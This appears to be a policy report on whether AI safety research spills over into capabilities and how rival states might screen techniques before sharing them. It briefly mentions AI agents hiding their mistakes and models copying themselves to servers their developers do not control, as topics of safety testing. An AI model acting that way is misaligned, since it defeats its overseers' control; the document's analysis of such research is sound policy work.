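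The guidance mainly covers harmful uses and accidents, such as facial recognition that helps a government watch vulnerable people. A technique that makes a chatbot better at reasoning may look harmless under this guidance, because a general improvement is not a misuse. Authors would have to recognise for themselves that the improvement could also be dangerous.

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company, deals directly with capabilities. It defines an infohazard as information that speeds up the development of AGI, such as code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The company also wants to hide its interest in a published technique, because showing interest could draw attention to the technique.

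Each project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, while a private one is open to named groups, such as another safety organisation. The company explains its caution with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them do so is

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

At 99% each, the chance is 74%. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, including senior managers.

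Conjecture's policy has detailed rules on who may know a secret but little guidance on which ideas are dangerous. Conjecture acknowledges that some leaks matter much more than others, and that which ones is usually unclear in advance. It therefore starts with secrecy whenever progress in capabilities is conceivable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation in Berkeley, had announced a similar default in 2018, keeping its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

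In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that mechanistic interpretability researchers publish low-risk work widely, but first show work with high potential for capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations. They thought the choice should depend on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities. That balance is especially hard to estimate for interpretability findings.

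Anthropic has said it does not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. Outsiders can't tell from this description how large a risk the company would accept. In 2026 it published the software for its automated alignment researchers, so it evidently tolerates some potential spillover.

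| Framework | Who decides | At what stage | Threshold for withholding | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Authors | Usually when writing the paper | None | None required |
| Partnership on AI | Authors, research leaders, and conferences or journals | From early in the research to peer review | None fixed | Recommended, through peer review and a separate risk review |
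| Conjecture | Project lead and a company coordinator; the whole project team before publication | At the start, and again before publication | Secret if capabilities progress is conceivable | Strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve publication |
| Anthropic | The company | Before release | Case by case, weighing safety benefit against acceleration | None mentioned |

When Conjecture published its policy in July 2022, its outside check was still a plan. The company was approaching possible reviewers but had not confirmed any.

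### One technique under two frameworks

Suppose a laboratory develops a practical reward-modelling method for specialised feedback. The method learns whose judgements to trust on each subject and gives them more weight. In tests, a chatbot trained this way gives dangerous medical advice half as often, and its score on a general exam rises from 70% to 72%.

Under the X-risk questionnaire, the researchers could answer question 9 by pointing out that the method improves safety much more than it improves the exam score. For question 10, they could warn that the method would make any chatbot a better product. They should probably tick all four boxes, because answering medical questions is a common capabilities task, the method makes the chatbot more helpful, educated people know more medicine, and the chatbot is safer partly because it is right more often. They could then publish the method, the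 code and the completed questionnaire together.

Under Conjecture's policy, the project should have been secret from the start, because better reward modelling could conceivably improve capabilities. The medical results would not automatically change that. Publication would require agreement from everyone on the project and a strong majority of the outside reviewers. The reviewers might decide that halving dangerous advice is worth two points on an exam, but the policy has no formula for comparing the two.

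Both frameworks cover the same possible spillover, but they place the burden of proof differently. Researchers who answer the questionnaire can publish unless they decide against it, whereas a team at Conjecture must first convince others that it should publish. If the exam score had stayed at 70%, the researchers would have had a better answer to question 9, but the project at Conjecture would still have begun in secret.

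The frameworks can also disagree in the opposite direction. A method for detecting hidden malicious behaviour might increase an army's trust in its AI systems without improving their general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika had reason to mention this effect under Question 10. Conjecture's policy covers only information about AGI capabilities, so the company could class the method as public even if it would benefit a rival's armed forces.

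Neither framework includes questions about what a particular rival already knows or how soon it could develop the method alone. However, Conjecture's system allows sharing with named people or groups instead of with everyone, which is closer to the choice a government faces.

### Self-assessment and outside review

The main argument for letting researchers assess their own work, given by Partnership on AI, is that they understand it best. They know which parts are new, what they tried and abandoned, and which results they do not fully trust. They can also act early, before a reviewer has anything to read. Even the quality of an outside review depends on the information researchers provide.

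But researchers usually want to publish, since a paper can bring a job, a grant or a reputation, and they have often finished the work by the time they fill in a questionnaire. They may sincerely underestimate the spillover, or describe it in a way that makes publication seem reasonable. The questionnaire also favors less candid authors. Daniels-Koch and Freedman state their doubts openly, which makes their small simulated experiments look riskier than Zou and colleagues' work on large language models.

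An author who knows a technique well may still miss uses that an engineer at another laboratory, or an official who follows a rival's military programmes, could notice. Partnership on AI accepts that many researchers feel poorly equipped to predict consequences, and hopes they will improve with practice. It also lists access to qualified reviewers as an unsolved problem.

Outside reviewers have their own biases and disagreements. The people Conjecture was considering included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI, and Christiano, who thought his own early work had done little to hasten powerful AI. A panel's verdict on a reward-modelling method could depend heavily on which of them it included. Reviewers from companies may also have a commercial interest in publishing or suppressing a technique.

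Review also lets more people learn the secret. On Conjecture's assumptions, ten outside reviewers who each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret have only a 60% chance of all keeping it. A smaller panel would be safer but would know about fewer fields. Reviewers could sometimes avoid learning the method itself by asking the authors for test results with and without it, but they would have to trust that the authors chose the right tests.

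## How have analysts judged whole areas of safety research?

Analysts who advise on cooperation between rival states usually judge areas of safety research, such as verification or evaluation, rather than single techniques. Governments can discuss an area without revealing anything. To decide together whether an unpublished technique is safe to share, they would have to describe it to each other, which would already reveal it.

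Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to stop agents from hiding their mistakes, and officials ask a panel of American and Chinese engineers to check the method for spillover. The panel can't do this without knowing what the training examples look like and how the method scores an agent's reports. If the panel concludes that the method would help Chinese developers too much, its Chinese members will already know how the method works.

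Even a vague conversation can reveal information. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that if a developer mentions it has begun testing for a particular dangerous capability, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to having it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related finding from Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

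When two states plan joint research, they can only judge the area as a whole, because the techniques it will produce don't exist yet.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to compare areas of safety research. They consider four risks. Two are the kinds of spillover described earlier, frontier advance and differential advance. The third is that cooperation could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to them. The fourth is that a partner could use the cooperation to cause harm, by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software or misusing shared computers.

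They rated four areas in which states had begun to cooperate or experts had prominently called for it.

| Area | Frontier advance | Differential advance | Exposure of sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
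| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as which data its developer trained it on. The two sides can restrict the claims to things they both already know about, so they learn little from the checking itself. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Working together still carries risks. An inspector in a data centre may notice its security systems, and a state that helps write the verification software may build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

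*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a separate case for verification, arguing that every country benefits if all adopt the same methods. It cites as precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for monitoring a nuclear test treaty while still competing in nuclear weapons.

Protocols, such as agreed procedures for reporting incidents, do well on all four risks because they mostly record shared knowledge. States sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies, but that is a different problem from spillover.

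Analysts consider infrastructure less suitable for sharing because computers and research software have so many uses. They also consider evaluation less suitable, partly because tests for biological or cyber dangers draw on specialist knowledge that governments protect, and partly because elicitation methods and the tests themselves can help a rival improve its models. If the two sides test models together, one may need privileged access to the other's systems.

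The differences are small. No rating in the table is worse than moderate, and the areas are only half a step apart in the two columns about spillover. The ranking therefore depends at least as much on leaks and sabotage as on spillover, so a government worried only about spillover has less reason to prefer protocols to evaluation than the overall ranking suggests.

### What the ratings leave out

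These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure spillover in any area. They also left the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, so a state that followed the table could end up cooperating only where there is little to gain. They do not claim to have found the best areas for cooperation, and they say that states need not avoid the two harder ones.

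The four areas that Bucknall and colleagues assess do not cover alignment training, which includes RLHF. Work in those areas mostly doesn't change how a model behaves, so their results are little help in judging the techniques whose spillover is best documented.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every state has an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent system. This is a good reason to want a rival to have those solutions, but a state also has to consider what else the rival could do with them, as the history of RLHF shows.

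### Other places to draw the line

RAND prefers non-technical subjects because they are less likely than technical ones to reveal how advanced systems work. It thinks even meetings that only restate points of agreement could build the relationships needed for closer cooperation later. Diplomats can easily check whether a subject is technical, but the rule is crude. It counts against verification research, which is highly technical, although Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the easier areas for cooperation.

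Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, apply two tests to topics for unofficial talks. The first is whether a discussion would cause what they call proliferation, the spread of knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. The second is whether it would reveal how capable a country's AI already is when its government would rather not disclose this. A rival that learns a country has excellent AI for cyber defence, for example, can invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other way, even if it learns nothing about how to build such AI.

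Most of the topics they recommend, including regulation and "red lines" that developers should not cross, pass both tests as long as participants keep to public information. Unlike RAND, they would also share technical insights from some areas of safety research:

- **Multi-agent safety** aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Guest and Williams expect little proliferation because the work improves the interactions rather than each system's abilities.
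- **Power aversion** would stop systems from acquiring money or influence that nobody told them to acquire. It might make them less capable at tasks that require influence.
- **Anomaly detection** mainly adds a safeguard, and false alarms can even slow a system down.

The case for sharing multi-agent safety research looks weaker now that companies deploy agents in large numbers. A company or an army that runs hundreds of agents at once would value a method that keeps them from obstructing one another, even if it made no single agent more capable.

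Guest and Williams are also wary of sharing tests for offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon. They are more willing to share tests for evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control, because a rival could hardly use a system that escapes its own operators as a weapon. But they concede that this division is imprecise. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had studied whether models could replicate on their own, and its methods might help people build better agents. This concern matters more now than in 2024 because agents have become a major focus of the industry.

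Guest and Williams, like Bucknall and colleagues, do not weigh these dangers against the benefits of talking. They say they would welcome research on how to weigh the two, because many technical safety insights will probably contribute at least somewhat to proliferation.

### Sceptics and Chinese analysts

Some American analysts reject cooperation with China in any area of AI safety research. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, base their case on China's record. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear energy programme around a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also say China has broken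 promises on climate and on sanctions against North Korea. They expect China to offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology and then break the agreement.

This objection is about the partner, so choosing a different research area cannot answer it. The Westinghouse case is a fair warning that a joint project can leak far more than the parties meant to share. It is much less relevant to an exchange that gives the partner no access to a company's staff or files, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident.

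Chinese analysts have their own criteria, and spillover is not prominent among them. After the summit of May 2026, aisafetychina summarised the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants cooperation to be reciprocal, limited to high-risk issues, and open to developing countries. Her examples of reciprocal exchange include methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks for reviewing technology or assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. Protocols may therefore be harder to agree on than their row of minimal ratings implies, because China may reject any that the United States writes alone.

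Xiao sorts topics by shared interest and political sensitivity. She puts misuse by criminals and terrorists first, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Malfunctions of advanced systems come next, and she sees room to agree on evaluation methods and on testing before release. She thinks wider social effects, such as those on children and employment, may be the least sensitive subject. In her view the main obstacles are political rather than technical. One would expect this view from the country that is behind, since any differential advance from shared American research would favour it.

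### How the judgements changed in 2026

Many analysts have since turned to the areas that Bucknall and colleagues considered harder, especially evaluation. The change began with *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists. It described "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely. It cited Bucknall and colleagues for three examples: certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The first two match their findings, but they had rated evaluation as harder.

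*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the three examples and makes the stronger claim that developers face "minimal downside risks" in collaborating on such work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and Bucknall himself. Agreement among competitors is some evidence for the claim, because they would be harmed if it were wrong. But the document offers no measurements of spillover. It also reports that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, so that progress on these problems is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". That counts against the claim, because a rival's companies would benefit from the progress too.

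In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two governments exchange testing protocols, techniques for containing models, and alignment methods that make models do what their users intend. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, but they suggest no way of screening the techniques to be shared. Their proposal therefore covers RLHF and similar research, which Bucknall and colleagues left out.

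Negotiators apply different standards. In September 2026 Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a poll of people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues and people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value in reducing serious risks. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, misuse by non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger that models could help people build chemical, biological or similar weapons. Neither group rated the topics for spillover. Detailed work on biological and chemical weapons would require some of the most sensitive knowledge in the field of evaluation, so a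 topic that appeals to diplomats can still be risky to discuss in depth.

### When an area's label misleads

Techniques within one area can differ more in capability spillover than the areas themselves do. Anomaly detection is on Guest and Williams' list of safer topics, but Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that one way to improve it is to build a more accurate image classifier. If an American team did this for a camera that watches for unfamiliar vehicles and then shared the work as anomaly detection research, the partner would receive a better classifier, which an army could use to recognise ordinary vehicles as well.

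"Verification" can also include techniques that spill over, such as model checking, which searches the states a system can reach for any that break a rule. When it finds one, it can show engineers the steps that led there, which helps them repair the system and may teach them something new about it. For now the risk of spillover is small, because such methods work poorly on language models and complex agents.

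Judging research by its label can also block harmless work. Testing whether a chatbot invents facts or stereotypes people in Hindi or Swahili counts as evaluation, but it involves no military secrets or special elicitation methods. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, both software for testing models, count as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think general frameworks like these are unlikely to expose sensitive information.

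The paper notes such exceptions throughout but doesn't treat them evenly. It rates verification and protocols as low-risk for spillover on the assumption that the two sides will avoid the risky parts. States could do the same with evaluation, by testing for bias and leaving out biological weapons, but evaluation's rating for sensitive information reflects the weapons tests. One could defend the difference on the grounds that the weapons tests are the ones most worth sharing, but that requires a judgement about benefits, which the paper does not make.

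Two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, have proposed ways to judge research in finer detail than by whole area. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with evaluation, although he co-wrote the paper that rated it harder. He thinks the United States and China could discuss how to organise a red team, but not the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data or the specialist biology they feed into models. He would have AI companies help officials spot revealing details, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. Like the sceptics, he opposes any deal that trades advanced chips for promises about safety.

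In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) compares a technique's effect on safety with its effect on capability. If it makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. A state can estimate both figures on its own before offering the technique, which avoids the problem of joint review. But judging techniques one at a time can miss their combined effect. If a state shared 20 such techniques and their effects multiplied, the rival's models would become about 1.49 times as capable (1.02²⁰). Where technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan proposes that the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

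He also wants someone to monitor the balance between safety and capability closely, but it is unclear who would. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models. A June 2026 executive order began setting up a classified process for cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in the matter, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

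## How well do advance judgements predict spillover?

Nobody appears to have kept a systematic record of spillover forecasts and checked how many came true. That would require a dated judgement on each safety paper before publication and a later investigation of what developers did with the work. The evidence therefore comes mostly from related forecasts, such as predictions of how people would misuse a language model or which research ideas would work. These give little reason to trust experts' foresight, though most of them are not about spillover.

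### Following up the questionnaires

The nearest thing to a record of advance judgements is the handful of papers whose authors answered Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire. Later work gives some idea of how accurate the answers were for two of these papers.

Zou and colleagues expected that their methods for reading and altering a model's internal representations would not broadly improve capabilities. By 2025, researchers were using the approach to try to improve reasoning, which is on the questionnaire's list of general goals. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) applies control vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and its code is public. But one academic paper is weak evidence of large spillover. The evidence would be much stronger if a leading developer had adopted the method for a commercial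 model.

Fluri and colleagues, who looked for contradictions in models' answers, conceded that later work on passing such checks could improve capabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes an attempt to improve forecasts using such checks. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing. These add up to 110%, so someone who bet against both at those odds would be sure of a profit. A program called ArbitrageForecaster finds such opportunities and adjusts the probabilities to remove them, for instance to 55% and 45%. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used but not reliably more accurate, so in this case the feared spillover has not appeared.

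The other answers are harder to test. A company could give more weight to its expert contractors, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest, without citing their paper or telling anyone. Hou and Green's framework contains no technique to adopt.

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika also forecast that two goals often described as safety goals, modelling users' preferences and making models truthful, could have "predictable" spillover. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT five months later fits this forecast, as does Ren and colleagues' later finding that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. However, the claim about preferences partly described something already known, because OpenAI had published its InstructGPT results in March 2022.

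### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made a better-documented forecast about GPT-2, though it concerned misuse rather than spillover. When the company announced this language model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released those versions one at a time, finishing with the largest nine months after the announcement.

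OpenAI and its partners used the delay to test these fears, and OpenAI turned out to be right about what the model could do. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 write fake news stories, selected them for quality, and showed them to people. People found stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, which was close to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

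OpenAI found little evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. The company watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code.

This doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The delay may have prevented some misuse, and skilled groups such as state agencies are hard to observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 but not what they had done with it. Nine months is also a short time. Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build an easy-to-use public tool for producing text in bulk, but thought it was hard to predict when. Three years later, ChatGPT let anyone generate fluent text.

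A government worried about spillover would have been at least as interested in the uses OpenAI welcomed. Programmers were already using GPT-2 to complete code, and the writing-software company Grammarly had published a paper on using it to correct grammar. Solaiman and colleagues rightly list these as benefits, but a rival's companies could have had them too.

The delay also failed to keep the model out of other people's hands. Students in Munich and at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 independently. One decided not to publish after talking to researchers, while another group published its version partly to show that this could be done. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes an even shorter delay. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the model itself, and someone leaked the model after 12 days. Studying a system's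 social effects usually takes weeks to years, so a reviewer who wants to learn from early use may not have enough time before other people obtain the model.

### What authors foresee

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, usually by saying that the requirement did not apply; this share was 25% for theoretical papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. In a survey the paper cites, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

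Nobody seems to have checked whether the predictions came true, but the broader impact statements do show what authors look for. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a random sample of 300 statements and counted the subjects that came up.

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
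| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Working in more settings or at larger scale | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Employment and work | 6% |

Efficiency, accuracy and the ability to work in more settings are all capability gains, and authors mostly presented them as benefits. They often foresaw the gains that a spillover screen is meant to detect, but had no reason to report them as dangers. A screen limited to harms would therefore miss much of what authors already know.

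Some of the warnings were too general to be useful. One group wrote that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception". This is probably true, but it doesn't help an official choose between 50 papers on reinforcement learning. Others argued that their method only improved on existing ones, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. Nearly all researchers in a field could say the same of their own papers, even while the field as a whole advanced quickly.

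*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which came between the robot experiments and InstructGPT, describes its techniques as generic and usable wherever people can judge the results. It warns that they could help someone train a manipulative model and could put people out of work, and it lists dialogue first among possible applications. Two years before ChatGPT, the researchers had therefore named the application that made RLHF famous. They didn't say how much more useful a chatbot would become, or that its success might speed up competition between AI companies. A state deciding whether to share a technique needs some idea of the size and timing of its effects as well as their direction.

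The conference's reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that NeurIPS sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statement or removed a problematic dataset. Nobody can judge the advisers' accuracy from these decisions, because nobody knows what the rejected papers would have led to.

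Outside such requirements, researchers give the matter less attention. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists for *That's important, but* and found that most considered it important to think about unintended consequences but rarely did so. The interviewees had no formal process for it and were under pressure to publish quickly. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) criticises many papers on responsible AI for not discussing the harm they might do themselves. Researchers who see their work as a way to reduce harm may be slow to look for harm it could cause.

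### Predicting which idea will work

To predict spillover, a reviewer has to judge how well a technique will work on tasks its inventors may not have had in mind. Even when the task is known, researchers find such predictions hard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in language processing descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a named set of benchmarks.

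The test used 45 pairs of ideas on five topics. Five specialists judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Even the best-performing specialists on each topic, picked once the results were known, were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as challenging, so the specialists might have done better on ordinary ones.

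The specialists agreed with their own panel's majority 75.1% of the time. This sounds like a shared judgement, but each person's vote helps to make the majority. If five people toss coins, the larger side contains five of them in 2 of the 32 possible outcomes, four in 10 and three in 20. On average, the share who agree with the majority is

(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) = 110 / 160 = 69%

The specialists therefore agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. When four out of five reviewers clear a technique, an official should not take the vote itself as proof that they have relevant knowledge.

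Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and let it look up older papers. The trained model was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585, while the untrained model did no better than guessing. The trained model was also right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) involving unpublished ideas, where it could not have seen the answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

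A government could perhaps train a similar system to predict spillover, but such systems learn from thousands of past results, and there is no comparable collection of safety papers labelled with the spillover they caused. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of ideas for training much smaller models on the same kind of question. Spillover labels would also be harder to obtain than benchmark scores, because papers report their scores but seldom report how their work was later used.

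### How long to wait

Anyone building such a collection would have to decide how long to follow each paper. Two American studies from the 1960s show how much this choice can matter. Both traced successful technologies back to the research behind them to determine whether research with a practical goal contributed more than research without one.

Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, a Department of Defense study, compared recent weapons systems with ones that did a similar job 10 to 20 years earlier. It looked back about 20 years and gave most of the credit to research with a practical goal. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, responded with TRACES, a study that followed civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, going as far back as the 1850s. About 70% of the research events it found had no practical mission. These were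 most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight's time limit would have excluded most of them.

The time limit may not explain the whole disagreement. Pirtle and Moore (2019), in *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, point out that Hindsight's research events became rarer towards the 20-year limit. If much basic research lay just beyond that limit, one would expect them to become more common. TRACES also stopped counting when each innovation appeared, which left out engineering work done afterwards. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the military's findings. Each study favoured the kind of research that its sponsor had reason to defend, so it matters who traces spillover as well as how far back they trace it.

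AI develops faster than the technologies in TRACES did, but the same problem can arise within a few years. Someone who checked in 2020 on the 2017 RLHF paper would have found its method applied to simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. A prediction of little spillover would have looked correct then but badly wrong two years later.

Project Hindsight also suggests why such predictions are difficult. Sherwin and Isenson found that better weapons came from many innovations working together, and that only 10% of these existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. A forecaster at that time could have understood one of the innovations perfectly and still not known what engineers would combine it with. Similarly, RLHF became valuable once developers had large language models to use it on, and they had none in 2017.

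### The base-rate problem

Even a fairly good screen will produce mostly false alarms if large spillover is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 safety papers have large spillover, and a screen catches 60% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 6 papers correctly and 99 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large spillover | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Little or no spillover | 99 | 891 | 990 |
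| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The screen raises 105 flags and only 6 are right, or about 6%. In general, if *b* is the share of papers with large spillover, *s* the share of these that the screen catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers have large spillover, and reviewers flag 60% of those 10 and 10% of the rest. They would flag 6 papers correctly and 99 wrongly, so about 5.7% of the flags would be right. Nobody knows the true values, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 100 of the 1,000 papers had large spillover, 40% of the flags would be right.

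The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would help more than catching more papers. If a screen caught all 10 papers but still flagged 10% of the others, 9% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 6 but flagged just 1% of the others, 38% would be correct. Reducing false alarms requires reviewers to get better at recognising harmless papers, which is difficult when a questionnaire covers goals as broad as helpfulness and efficiency.

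Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge this screen, which classifies 897 of 1,000 papers correctly. A reviewer who cleared every paper without reading it would be right about 990, but would miss all 10 that cause spillover.

A forecasting track record also takes longer to build if large spillover is rare. If one paper in 100 has it, a follow-up of four papers has a 96% chance of finding no cases (0.99⁴), however accurate the forecasts were. Finding 10 cases would take a follow-up of about 1,000 papers, possibly over many years.

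### What a poor screen is still good for

Well-known failures make screening look worse than it is. In the example, people would later write about the four papers that the screen missed, but not the 891 that it correctly cleared. People have written about RLHF, for instance, whose commercial success most researchers did not foresee.

Most safety papers may spill over very little. If so, a state that shared them by default would usually be right, and the screen would make that default slightly safer. In the example, about one in 224 cleared papers has large spillover, compared with one in 100 before screening. But those few papers may cause most of the damage, and a state that shared all 895 cleared papers would still hand over four techniques with large spillover.

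The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a paper is flagged. If officials withhold every flagged paper, they block 99 harmless ones to stop 6 with large spillover. This is worthwhile only if sharing a paper with large spillover does at least 16.5 times as much damage as withholding a harmless one (99 / 6). Some would say it easily does. Others would point out that safety research does good only if people can use it, and that a rival's accident could also do great damage.

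Screening works much better if a flag only leads to a second check. Suppose officials test a model with and without each flagged technique, and these tests correctly identify 90% of the papers with large spillover and wrongly flag 5% of the others. On average, 5.4 of the 6 real cases would remain, along with about 5 false alarms. About half of the remaining flags would be correct, and officials would have run 105 tests instead of 1,000. This calculation assumes that the tests do not repeat the screen's mistakes, which would be false for a technique whose main use nobody has thought of yet. The tests also cannot recover the four papers with large spillover that the screen cleared.

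A second look is useful only if it can change what happens, and experience at AI conferences is discouraging. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched 47,893 submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. They then identified 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that later appeared elsewhere. The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of these, had mainly changed how they discussed it in another 153, and had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 (17%). After rejection, authors often dropped concessions they had made while the reviewers could still raise their scores.

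These figures may understate the effect of flags, since Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned. The flags concerned matters such as privacy and fairness rather than spillover. A government can also refuse to share a technique, whereas a rejected author can try another conference. But a laboratory might take a flagged technique to a different agency, or offer a reworded version a year later. Reviewers can also change their minds, as an American panel did over bird-flu research in 2012. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit confidentially disclose earlier flags and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent reviewer would then consider the concern without having to follow the first decision.

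## What would a rival gain that it would not soon have anyway?

A technique can have large spillover and still give a rival very little, because the rival may already use it or be about to work it out. A decision to share should therefore depend on counterfactual value, which is how much sharing would change what the rival knows and does. To estimate this, officials need to know whether the rival already has the technique, how long the rival would take to find or obtain it alone (the rediscovery time), and whether the rival would use it. They also need to know how much the technique would reduce accidents and how much more capable it would make the rival's systems.

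### An invented example

Suppose a rival's AI systems have a 0.4% chance of causing a serious accident each month, and an American technique would cut this to 0.3%. The rival doesn't have the technique and would need eight months to rediscover it. Once it knows the technique, there is a one in two chance that it adopts it. All these numbers are invented. The risk that sharing removes is roughly

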